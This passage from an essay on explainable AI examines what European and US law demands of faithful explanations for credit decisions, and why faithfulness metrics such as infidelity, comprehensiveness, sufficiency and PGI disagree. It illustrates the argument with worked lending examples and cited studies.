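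The Court accepted that officials may have unstated reasons, including political ones, and that courts should normally judge an agency by the reasons it gives. It intervened because the only reason Ross gave appeared to have played no real part in his decision. A similar standard for AI explanations would reject the letter citing the neighbour's short history, which added nothing to her score. It might accept a letter citing her delinquency, which did contribute, even though the letter left out her sex.

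### How correct an explanation has to be

Fresz and colleagues work out what different fields of European law require of an explanation method. They conclude that all of these fields require faithfulness, which they call "correctness", but for different reasons.

In company law, directors who rely on advice can be liable if it turns out badly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set conditions for relying on an outside expert in its 2011 ISION judgment. The expert must be independent and qualified, and the directors must supply full information and check that the advice is plausible. Fresz and colleagues apply the same conditions to advice from a model. They reject some scholars' view that directors could simply compare the advice with their knowledge of the market, because a plausibility check has to examine the advice itself for wrong assumptions, gaps and contradictions. An explanation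 that does not match the model would leave the directors nothing relevant to examine.

Data protection law requires an explanation that helps a person object to a decision and learn how to obtain a different one. The explanation must be correct to do either. Fresz and colleagues think a counterfactual alone may not be enough, since a person can learn little from it about how the model reached its decision, and they recommend also giving the importance of each feature. The Court of Justice was more permissive in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

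Product safety and liability law raise a different problem, because a manufacturer wants to show that its model has no defects, and a partly wrong explanation of the whole model could miss one. Fresz and colleagues think that only interpretable models can provide the necessary guarantee. But a limited explanation can still reveal a defect. For example, a tool that only detects whether a model used a protected trait would have found the lender's extra point for women.

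Since most current methods cannot guarantee correctness, Fresz and colleagues accept agreement between several methods as a substitute in all three fields. They acknowledge that the methods could agree and still be wrong. The refused applicant's case suggests this is a serious weakness. LIME's wide fit and the Shapley values give identical numbers for her four faults. A lender could present this as confirmation, although the wide fit wrongly predicts the effect of removing any one of them. The narrow fit and the counterfactual also agree, but they put short history and high utilization first, so whether the methods agree depends on which ones the lender compares.

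Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to rank explanation methods by how well they meet the Act's requirements. They collected 30 surveys covering over 100 methods, focused on those cited by at least ten surveys, and scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT produced the initial scores, which the researchers then checked against the literature, changing every one.

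One of the researchers, a legal expert, worked out which properties each part of the Act requires. On this reading, an explanation under Article 86 must include all the inputs that influenced the output and no others. It must also be short and stable, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is only partly required, and an account of the model's full rationale is not required. The text of Article 86 contains none of these requirements, so the study scores methods against an interpretation of it.

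The properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Within each, the study computes a weighted average,

$$w = \frac{\sum_s \lambda_s \cdot \text{score}(s)}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

where the scores are rescaled to a maximum of 1, and λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that is partly required. The overall score is the plain average of the categories that the article requires. A method gets no score if it explains the wrong thing, for example the whole model when the article concerns one decision.

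The table applies this formula to the study's ratings for Article 86. Anchors finds a short if-then rule for a prediction. RuleSHAP extracts rules using SHAP, and CEM searches for the smallest set of features whose presence or absence determines the output. DiCE produced the counterfactuals that the legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* judged.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
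|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scores highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84, followed by RuleSHAP at 0.70) and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires (0.76, followed by RuleSHAP at 0.73).

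The order below SHAP is sensitive to small changes in the ratings. If the researchers had rated Anchors 4 instead of 5 for brevity, its overall score for Article 86 would have fallen to 0.61, moving it from second place to fifth. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but their test did not vary the ratings, which are less certain than the weights.

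SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is also questionable. The study gives SHAP this score for crediting only inputs that contribute. Interventional Shapley values do so, but conditional ones can credit an input that the model never uses. Even correct values can mislead once a lender shortens the list, as in the refused applicant's two-reason notice. Sovrano and colleagues recommend their scores only as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. The ranking supports preferring SHAP to LIME, but a lender cannot use it to determine whether a particular explanation is faithful enough for Article 86.

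### Which rules require a match

The rules differ in how clearly they require a match, and in what the explanation has to match.

| Source of the duty | Who can demand or use the explanation | What it must match |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | The principal factors actually scored or considered |
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | Person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the data used |
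| AI Act, Article 13 | Organization that uses the system | Open; the text asks for enough transparency to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by the decision | Open; the text asks for the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| *Department of Commerce v. New York* | Court reviewing a federal agency | A reason that really played a part in the agency's decision |
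| EU law on misuse of powers | Court reviewing an EU institution | The main purpose of the measure |

The neighbour could challenge the letter about her short history under Regulation B, because the letter omits every factor that raised her score. If the decision was fully automated, she would also have a good case under the GDPR, because the letter does not describe the procedure the lender applied. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, she would first have to persuade a court that a meaningful explanation must be true.

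A letter based on a surrogate that is right in most cases would be harder to judge. None of these rules sets a maximum error or specifies which inputs a lender should change to measure it. The withdrawn US circular came closest by requiring creditors to validate their approximations, but it did not prescribe a test.

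## How faithfulness is measured, and why the measures disagree

A court deciding whether a lender's approximate explanation was accurate enough would need a way to measure the error. Researchers have proposed many. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected 362 publications on metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, not all of which concern faithfulness. It found no agreed standard for choosing among the metrics. The choice matters to the refused applicant because two reasonable metrics can rank the letters the lender might send her in opposite orders.

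### The assumptions behind the tests

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg looked for what the existing tests had in common. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning process, but they point out that nobody has defined when two reasoning processes are the same. Researchers rely on three assumptions instead.

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A surrogate whose decisions differ from the original's is therefore unfaithful.
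- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that explains similar cases differently is therefore unfaithful.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A row of numbers can then be faithful, and researchers can test it by deleting the inputs with the highest numbers.

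Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without endorsing them, and simple lending rules break two of them. Rules A and B break one because their decisions matched for every past applicant, even though A used utilization and B used inquiries. The invented lender's joint penalty breaks the linearity assumption because a short history adds either 4 points or nothing, depending on utilization.

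Tests based on the prediction assumption have another weakness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It shows that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score, which a lender could achieve by sending everyone the same letter.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether people make better decisions with the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han,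 Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) report an experiment that supports this caution. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors explanations of image classifiers, each with a made-up faithfulness score. Participants who knew how to classify the images trusted a model when its explanation highlighted what they would have looked at themselves, while those without that knowledge tended to rely on the score.

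Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models need testing. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that explanations built into a model have full fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg treat built-in interpretability as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention weights, which a language network uses to combine words. Many researchers read these weights as explanations until later studies cast doubt on them. Yang and colleagues seem right about the lender's formula, which is the whole computation, but attention weights are only one of many steps in a network's computation.

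By 2020, researchers were mostly using these tests to refute explanation methods by counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because an explanation simpler than its model loses information, so it must go wrong for some inputs. Rudin starts from much the same premise and concludes that lenders should give up black boxes. Jacovi and Goldberg instead want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for a particular model and task, for a group of similar inputs, or for a single case, which would suit the refused applicant best.

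### Comparing predicted outputs with real ones

When the explanation is a surrogate model *g*, the simplest measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original model *f*:

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

The term for case $x_i$ is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. For explanations of a single case, Han and colleagues count only altered copies of that case, and they also treat outputs as agreeing if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

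Which of the lender's two LIME fits counts as more faithful depends on that tolerance. The wide fit is off from the model's score by exactly 1 point on all sixteen combinations of faults. The narrow fit is within 0.4 points on twelve of them but off by 3.24 points on the four with neither a short history nor high utilization.

| What counts as the same output | Wide fit | Narrow fit |
|---|---|---|
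| Same decision | 75% | 100% |
| Scores within 0.5 points | 0% | 75% |
| Scores within 1.5 points | 100% | 75% |

Other measures compare changes in the output. Yeh and colleagues define the infidelity of an explanation φ as

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = E_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *I* is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution μ that the researcher chooses. $I^{\top}\phi$ is the drop in output predicted from the explanation, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. If each fault is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the predicted drop is the sum of the values for the removed faults.

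The Shapley values for the refused applicant are 2 for short history, 2 for high utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. The narrow fit gives 3.6, 3.6, 3 and 2.5. Removing the faults one at a time lowers her score by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The Shapley values for short history and high utilization are each off by 2, so the infidelity of the Shapley values is (4 + 4)/4 = 2, while the narrow fit's is 0.08. Removing all four at once lowers the score by 9.5. The Shapley values add up to 9.5, so their infidelity in this test is 0, while the narrow fit predicts a drop of 12.7 and has an infidelity of 10.24.

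Yeh and colleagues prove that the best-scoring explanation depends in general on how a researcher changes the inputs, so choosing the changes largely determines which method wins. Removing one input at a time favours explanations that give the effect of each removal. Replacing every input at once favours any explanation whose values sum to the total change in the model's output. A particular weighting of groups of inputs makes Shapley values optimal.

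*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses a correlation instead:

$$\text{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

*S* is a set of inputs of some fixed size, and $x^{\setminus S}$ is the case with those inputs replaced by their values at a reference point. A high correlation means the sets with the largest total values also cause the largest drops. The lender has few enough faults to test every set of each size.

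| Faults removed together | Shapley values | Narrow fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.87 |

When only one fault is removed, the drop is largest for short history and high utilization, as the narrow fit predicts. Any set of three faults includes at least one of those two, so removing the set always eliminates the joint penalty. The size of the drop then depends only on whether delinquency and inquiries are also removed, and the Shapley values rank the sets better than the narrow fit does.

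### Removing the reasons, or keeping only them

An adverse action notice names reasons without numbers, so it needs a different kind of test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, proposed two measures for explanations that pick out a few words. For a set of reasons *R* and a model score *s*,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

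where $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the named reasons and $x^{R}$ is the input with nothing else. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should fall once the reasons are gone. Sufficiency should be low, because the reasons alone should nearly reproduce the score. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question and do not claim that these measures are the best ones.

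Some faithfulness measures delete words from the input and use the model's probability for its answer as the score. For the lender, removing a fault means replacing the applicant's value with the faultless applicant's, and the score is the log-odds of default. The refused applicant scores 3.5. Suppose her notice names delinquency and inquiries as the reasons for refusal.

- Removing them leaves the joint penalty: −6 + 4 = −2. Comprehensiveness is 3.5 − (−2) = 5.5.
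- Keeping only them gives −6 + 3 + 2.5 = −0.5. Sufficiency is 3.5 − (−0.5) = 4.

Now suppose it names short history and delinquency.

- Removing them leaves high utilization, which adds nothing alone, and inquiries: −6 + 2.5 = −3.5. Comprehensiveness is 3.5 − (−3.5) = 7.
- Keeping only them gives −6 + 3 = −3. Sufficiency is 3.5 − (−3) = 6.5.

The notice naming short history and delinquency scores better on comprehensiveness (7 against 5.5) but worse on sufficiency (6.5 against 4), where lower is better. Using probabilities instead of log-odds would not change either ranking.

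The joint penalty causes the whole disagreement. If every fault contributed independently, the drop from removing the named faults and the drop from removing all the others would always sum to 9.5. Any gain in comprehensiveness would then lower sufficiency by the same amount, and the two measures would agree about every pair of notices. The sum is 5.5 + 4 = 9.5 for the notice naming delinquency and inquiries, but 13.5 for the notice naming short history and delinquency. The second notice names only one of the two faults that trigger the joint penalty, so the penalty disappears in both tests and is counted twice.

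Treating the joint penalty as one factor removes the conflict. A notice that names the joint penalty and delinquency has a comprehensiveness of 7 and a sufficiency of 2.5, and no other pair of factors does better on either measure. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* studies such disagreements for grouped inputs, such as patches of an image. But grouping can make a notice vaguer. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the value for a block of related fields does not identify which field to name. A large value for revolving credit could come from high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

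### Comparing people who share an explanation

The measures so far all alter one applicant's file. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, compare her with other people instead. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is the probability that another photograph with the same explanation gets the same label. Sufficiency, in their sense, is the probability that another photograph containing a zebra gets the same label, even if its own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". In symbols, with *e*(*x*) for the explanation of case *x*:

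$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ holds for } x'\big)$$

The other case *x′* comes from the population on which people use the model. Averaging over that population gives a score for the whole explanation system.

Suppose all sixteen combinations of faults are equally common among the lender's applicants. Of those with a delinquency and many inquiries, the lender refuses only the quarter who also have a short history and high utilization, so a notice naming delinquency and inquiries has a sufficiency of ¼ on Dasgupta and colleagues' measure. Of those with a short history and a delinquency, it refuses the half with high utilization, so a notice naming those two faults has a sufficiency of ½. Higher is better on this measure, so the second notice does better, but it does worse on DeYoung and colleagues' measure of the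 same name. The rankings differ because DeYoung and colleagues set the unnamed faults to absent, while Dasgupta and colleagues let them vary as they do among real applicants.

Sufficiency therefore depends on who applies. If nine in ten applicants with a delinquency and many inquiries also had both of the other faults, sufficiency would rise from 0.25 to 0.9 without any change to the model or the notice. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this, and suggest that an explanation of an animal recognizer might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

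They also prove that SHAP has perfect consistency. Its values sum to the model's score apart from a constant, so two people with the same values must have the same score. A lender loses this guarantee when it reports only the top reasons. The refused applicant and her neighbour have different Shapley values but the same top two reasons, and the neighbour got her loan. A consistency test that covered only the notices the lender sends would miss this problem, because everyone who receives one has been refused.

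### How often the measures disagree in practice

DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words with real models on seven text datasets: LIME, attention weights, and gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each word. They averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over several lengths of explanation. LIME scored best on both measures for six of the seven datasets. Gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness for all seven, while attention scored better than gradients on sufficiency for five. But on those five the difference in sufficiency was never more than 0.015, so the measures agreed that LIME was clearly best overall and disagreed about two methods that were nearly tied on sufficiency.

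Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, studied tables of data, including German credit records. They combined three explanation methods with four kinds of reference point on five datasets, then ranked the results by three metrics. One was the prediction gap on important features (PGI):

$$\text{PGI}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_j)\big|$$

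Each $\tilde{x}_j$ is a copy of the case with random changes to the *k* inputs that the explanation ranks highest, and a larger gap indicates greater faithfulness. The ablation metric measures how quickly the model's performance falls as inputs are disturbed in order of importance. Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes of the other sets, and the set closest to the rest is rated best.

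Barr and colleagues at the US bank Capital One conclude that there is little consensus among the metrics, but their results are more mixed. PGI and ablation gave the same top three combinations of method and reference point, in the same order, on all five datasets. Bottleneck distance never gave the same top combination as the other two, and only four of its fifteen top-three entries matched theirs. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that bottleneck distance has no built-in notion of faithfulness, and that a majority of poor explanations could outweigh a few good ones. Its disagreement with the others is therefore weak evidence that measures of faithfulness conflict.

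Their study of PGI's settings is stronger evidence. On a spam-detection dataset with 57 inputs, they varied *k* while keeping the model and explanation method fixed. One reference point gave the highest PGI for *k* up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third after that. They found no theoretical reason to prefer any value of *k*. Changing the kind of random disturbance also changed the ranking.

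The measures can disagree much more about explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to four models' explanations on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The metrics gave opposite verdicts in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses, and the rate ranged from 36% to 54% across the models.

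### One requirement or several

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of these conflicts. Every measure they consider settles three things: which cases to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

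where ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging. Σ stands for the three choices together. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, each of which keeps its original ranking of explanations. The table shows five of them.

| Measure | Comparison | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
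| Infidelity | Change the inputs by amounts from a chosen distribution | The score changes as the explanation predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace sets of *n* inputs | Sets with larger total values cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named inputs | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named inputs | The score stays high | One comparison |
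| PGI | Disturb the top *k* inputs | The prediction moves in either direction | Average |

They also prove that the conflicts are real by constructing one model with four yes-or-no inputs and three explanations of the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such conflicts and defend the third. People might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. The measures might be imperfect gauges of one agreed quantity, like thermometers that differ by a degree. Or people might share a single requirement that is incomplete until someone fills in the details for a particular use.

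They argue that the disagreement is not measurement error, because the rewritten measures reproduce the originals exactly. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ even when computed perfectly, as in the lender's case, so more accurate measurement would not make them agree. They acknowledge that some choices, such as the reference values for removed inputs, could be a matter of definition or a source of error, depending on the setting.

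Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures do not reflect rival concepts of faithfulness, because all of them judge accuracy by testing a claim against the model's scores for the original case and the comparison cases. This argument is weaker, because their framework admits only measures that work this way. It excludes the rival concept that an explanation must match the model's computation itself. Rudin would object that rule B is a false explanation of a lender that uses rule A, however many past decisions rule B reproduces, and Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to explanations of a model's behaviour that score or select inputs.

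They also have an argument that does not depend on the framework, and it seems convincing. A list of reasons or a row of numbers can be read in more than one way, so the demand that it be accurate is incomplete until somebody decides what it means, which depends on how it is used. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on those faults, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. Both claims concern the same model, and one can be nearer the truth than the other. An auditor should therefore settle what a notice means before choosing a measure to test that claim.

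The account assumes a fixed model, so it does not cover tests that delete an input from the training data and retrain the model. It also does not cover bottleneck distance, because that measure compares explanations with one another. Shanklin and colleagues think a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals, but they do not attempt it.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for adverse action notices to show how a setting can narrow the choice. Wells Fargo researchers proposed the procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure names the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved reference applicant. It can treat closely related inputs, such as several records of late payment, as one factor.

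Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure always selects the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. This version replaces groups of factors with the reference applicant's values and correlates the resulting drop in the applicant's score with the share of the named factors in each group. For the lender's four faults, single faults and groups of three count twice as much as pairs. With the faultless applicant as the reference, a notice naming delinquency and inquiries scores 0.69, and one naming short history and delinquency scores 0.60. The procedure therefore selects the first notice, which ranks higher on sufficiency but lower on comprehensiveness.

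They then ask whether the notice's form, the rules and the purposes of disclosure support each choice. All three favour a reference applicant near the approval line. In form, a notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her. Under the rules, one of the two methods in the official commentary on Regulation B compares her with people who barely passed. And the purposes of disclosure support the choice because a notice should help her see where she fell short.

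Nair and colleagues allow such a reference but see difficulties with using the nearest point on the approval line, because the line is an estimate and every applicant would get a different reference, which may be hard to explain to customers. Their illustration with simulated credit records instead takes the 75th percentile of each input. This reference applicant has a predicted default probability of 1.6%, while the cut-off is 25% and one of the refused applicants is at 29.4%. In log-odds these are about −4.12, −1.10 and −0.88. The procedure divides the 3.24-point difference between the reference applicant and the refused one, but only 0.22 points of it, or 7%, lie above the approval line. The other 93% separates a very safe applicant from a borderline one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that Shapley values can add up exactly without the reference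 being appropriate.

Whether two measures conflict can also depend on the reference. The table shows how three possible notices for the refused applicant score against the faultless applicant and against the neighbour, who just passed with a score of −0.5.

| Faults named | Comprehensiveness, faultless reference | Sufficiency, faultless reference | Comprehensiveness, neighbour as reference | Sufficiency, neighbour as reference |
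|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Short history, delinquency | 7 | 6.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Short history, high utilization | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 0 |

The neighbour also has a delinquency and many inquiries, so replacing those faults with her values changes nothing. With her values as the baseline, the notice naming short history and high utilization ties for the best comprehensiveness and has the best sufficiency. The two measures no longer rank any two of these notices in opposite orders.

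The legal setting gives less guidance on faults that act together. Nair and colleagues split a joint effect between the factors, which avoids counting it twice. This supports their ranking if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the difference, but the rules do not require that reading, since a notice need not quantify anything. The purpose of helping applicants correct errors is a reason not to split, because splitting with the faultless reference keeps both halves of the joint penalty out of a two-reason notice. Ranking faults by single corrections fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger the penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place.

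Shanklin and colleagues propose no rule to settle this, and they leave the procedure's other choices, how to score and combine responses, for later work. The hypothetical lender could avoid the problem by giving "short history together with high utilization" as a single reason, but a lender whose model contains hundreds of such combinations would still have to decide which ones to name.

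## Whether a good score shows a real match

Even a lender that chose its measure carefully could get a good score for a bad explanation. Researchers usually cannot test a faithfulness metric on a complex model by comparing its scores with the right explanation, because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Looking at the explanation does not help much either. Dembinsky and colleagues discuss heatmaps meant to show which parts of a photograph led a model to answer "bird". If the heatmap highlights the background, either the model relied on the background or the heatmap is wrong. A heatmap that highlights the bird could also be wrong, if the model relied on the background.

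### Inputs the model has never met

Many faithfulness metrics delete inputs and record how the model's score changes. A deletion can produce a case unlike anything in the training data, and the score may change only because the case is odd. Suppose a black box matches the lender's formula for every kind of applicant in its training data, which included nobody with high utilization and few inquiries. Removing the refused applicant's inquiries creates such a file. The formula scores it at 1.0, but the black box could give it any score, say −4, because it was never trained on files like this. Her score would then drop by 7.5 points, and inquiries would look like her most important fault. The drop would reveal little about how the model treats the applicants it normally scores.

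Deletion distorts text even more. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested whether training a model to rely less on stereotypes would also change how faithful its explanations were. Using 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, they trained LegalBERT, a language model specialized in legal text, to predict which of ten articles of the European Convention an applicant had accused a state of violating. In one version they added a penalty that pushed apart the model's representations of opposite words about warmth and competence, two qualities on which people tend to stereotype groups. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

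They then explained the predictions for 200 test judgments with SHAP and with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the model's output along a straight path from a reference point to the case. To measure sufficiency, they kept only the highest-ranked tokens (words or parts of words), replaced the rest with a marker for a missing word, and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. A smaller change is a better score.

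| Tokens kept | SHAP, ordinary model | SHAP, with penalty | Integrated Gradients, ordinary model | Integrated Gradients, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

The penalty made sufficiency worse in all five runs but did not make the predictions fairer to women or ethnic minorities. A control version, which paired the same words at random, had almost the same effect on sufficiency. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors have to measure fairness directly, because a change in explanation scores is not evidence about fairness.

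It is less certain that the explanations became less faithful. The model reads at most 512 tokens, so keeping 1% of a full-length input leaves about five tokens among 507 markers. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that such unnatural inputs may distort the scores, and their figures suggest that this happened. If the model relied on the highest-ranked tokens, keeping ten times as many should bring the prediction much closer to the original. It made almost no difference for the ordinary model and moved the prediction further from the original for the model with the penalty. Comprehensiveness, which replaces at most 10% of the tokens, hardly changed. The penalty may therefore have changed how the model responds to inputs with most of their words missing. SHAP also had to estimate up to 512 values from only 128 altered copies of each judgment, too few to determine them without further assumptions.

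One remedy for unnatural inputs is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which dates from 2019. Researchers delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest in every case, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. Because the new model is trained on cases with these deletions, test cases with the same deletions resemble its training data.

But the retrained model is not the one the explanation was about. Take the lender that decides by rule A (high utilization), although rule B (many inquiries) fits every past decision just as well. A model retrained without utilization uses inquiries instead and makes the same decisions. Accuracy does not fall, so ROAR gives the true explanation, utilization, a bad score. The false explanation, inquiries, gets the same bad score, because a model retrained without inquiries can still use utilization. ROAR measures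 how much information the remaining inputs contain, which may differ greatly from what the original model used.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing tests for which they already know part of the right answer. In a 2018 test, they compared heatmaps for trained image networks with heatmaps for networks of the same design whose weights were random. The untrained networks had learned nothing, so an explanation of what a network has learned should look quite different for them. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, report that the two sets of heatmaps looked strikingly similar for most methods. Randomizing the weights can expose a bad method, but passing the test does not show that a method is good. A method that scrambled the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because its output would change whenever the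 weights did.

Another approach is to plant a feature that the model has to use. Researchers have added artificial lesions to brain scans and trained networks to classify the lesions. If a network does this well, an explanation of it should highlight the lesions. The lender could do the same with invented records in which only a delinquency leads to default. This works only if no other input reveals the delinquency. The test also uses a model built for the purpose, and the explanation method may do worse on the lender's real model.

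Synthetic data give researchers control over every input. Each image in *XAI-TRIS*, a 2024 set of artificial images, contains a known pattern that determines its class. Explanation methods found the pattern less reliably when neighbouring background pixels resembled each other, as they do in photographs, than when the background was random noise. The methods also gave different explanations for different kinds of network, all at least 80% accurate. These differences need not be errors, since the networks may have used different pixels.

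More recent experiments suggest that some explanation methods respond to what stands out in an image. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which methods highlighted certain features whether those features helped with the task, were irrelevant to it, or had never appeared in training. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise concludes that explanations depend on how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

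Many of these benchmarks have their own weakness, because the known answer is about the data, not the model. Suppose everyone who applies in December has two extra inquiries because lenders are busier then, but December applicants default no more often than others. A good model would subtract those two inquiries, so the month would improve its predictions despite having no connection with default. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, from 2022, planted suppressors in synthetic data and found that many explanation methods gave them importance. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among these methods. They add that this mistake scores well on deletion tests, because deleting a suppressor makes predictions worse.

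Including the month is a mistake only if the explanation is supposed to be about default. The lender's model does use the month, so changing "December" to "June" in a file would change its score. An explanation that left the month out would do better on the benchmark but match the model less well.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), researchers simulated the data and the classifier so they could set exactly how correct each explanation was. They then tested how well 200 people could predict the AI's decisions. More correct explanations helped, but not at every level of correctness. A small gain on a faithfulness metric may therefore make no difference to readers, even if the metric is accurate.

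### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot in general answer simple questions about how a model behaves near a given case. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the reference points:

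$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the value for input *j*, and μ is the distribution of reference points. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, the method gives each input the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

A lender whose model has a single input, utilization, illustrates the proof. An applicant at 60% wants to know whether to pay down her cards a little. The reference applicant is at 0%. The table gives the scores from two possible models, and each model's score changes linearly between the points shown. As before, the lender refuses applicants who score above 0.

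| Utilization | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (reference) | −1 | −1 |
| 55% | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% (applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 65% | 2.5 | −0.5 |

With only one input, completeness alone determines that input's value, so any complete method gives utilization 1 − (−1) = 2 under both models. But paying down to 55% gets her the loan under the rising model and makes her score worse under the falling one, so she cannot tell from the value of 2 what to do. A third model could match the rising one from 55% to 65% and give the reference applicant a score of 1. Utilization would then have a value of zero, even though a small change in it would still decide whether she gets the loan.

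The general proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model has both. It requires an input that can take more than a few values, so it does not directly cover the invented lender's yes-or-no faults. It also requires that some reference points lie outside the region near the applicant, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour in that region with a different shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

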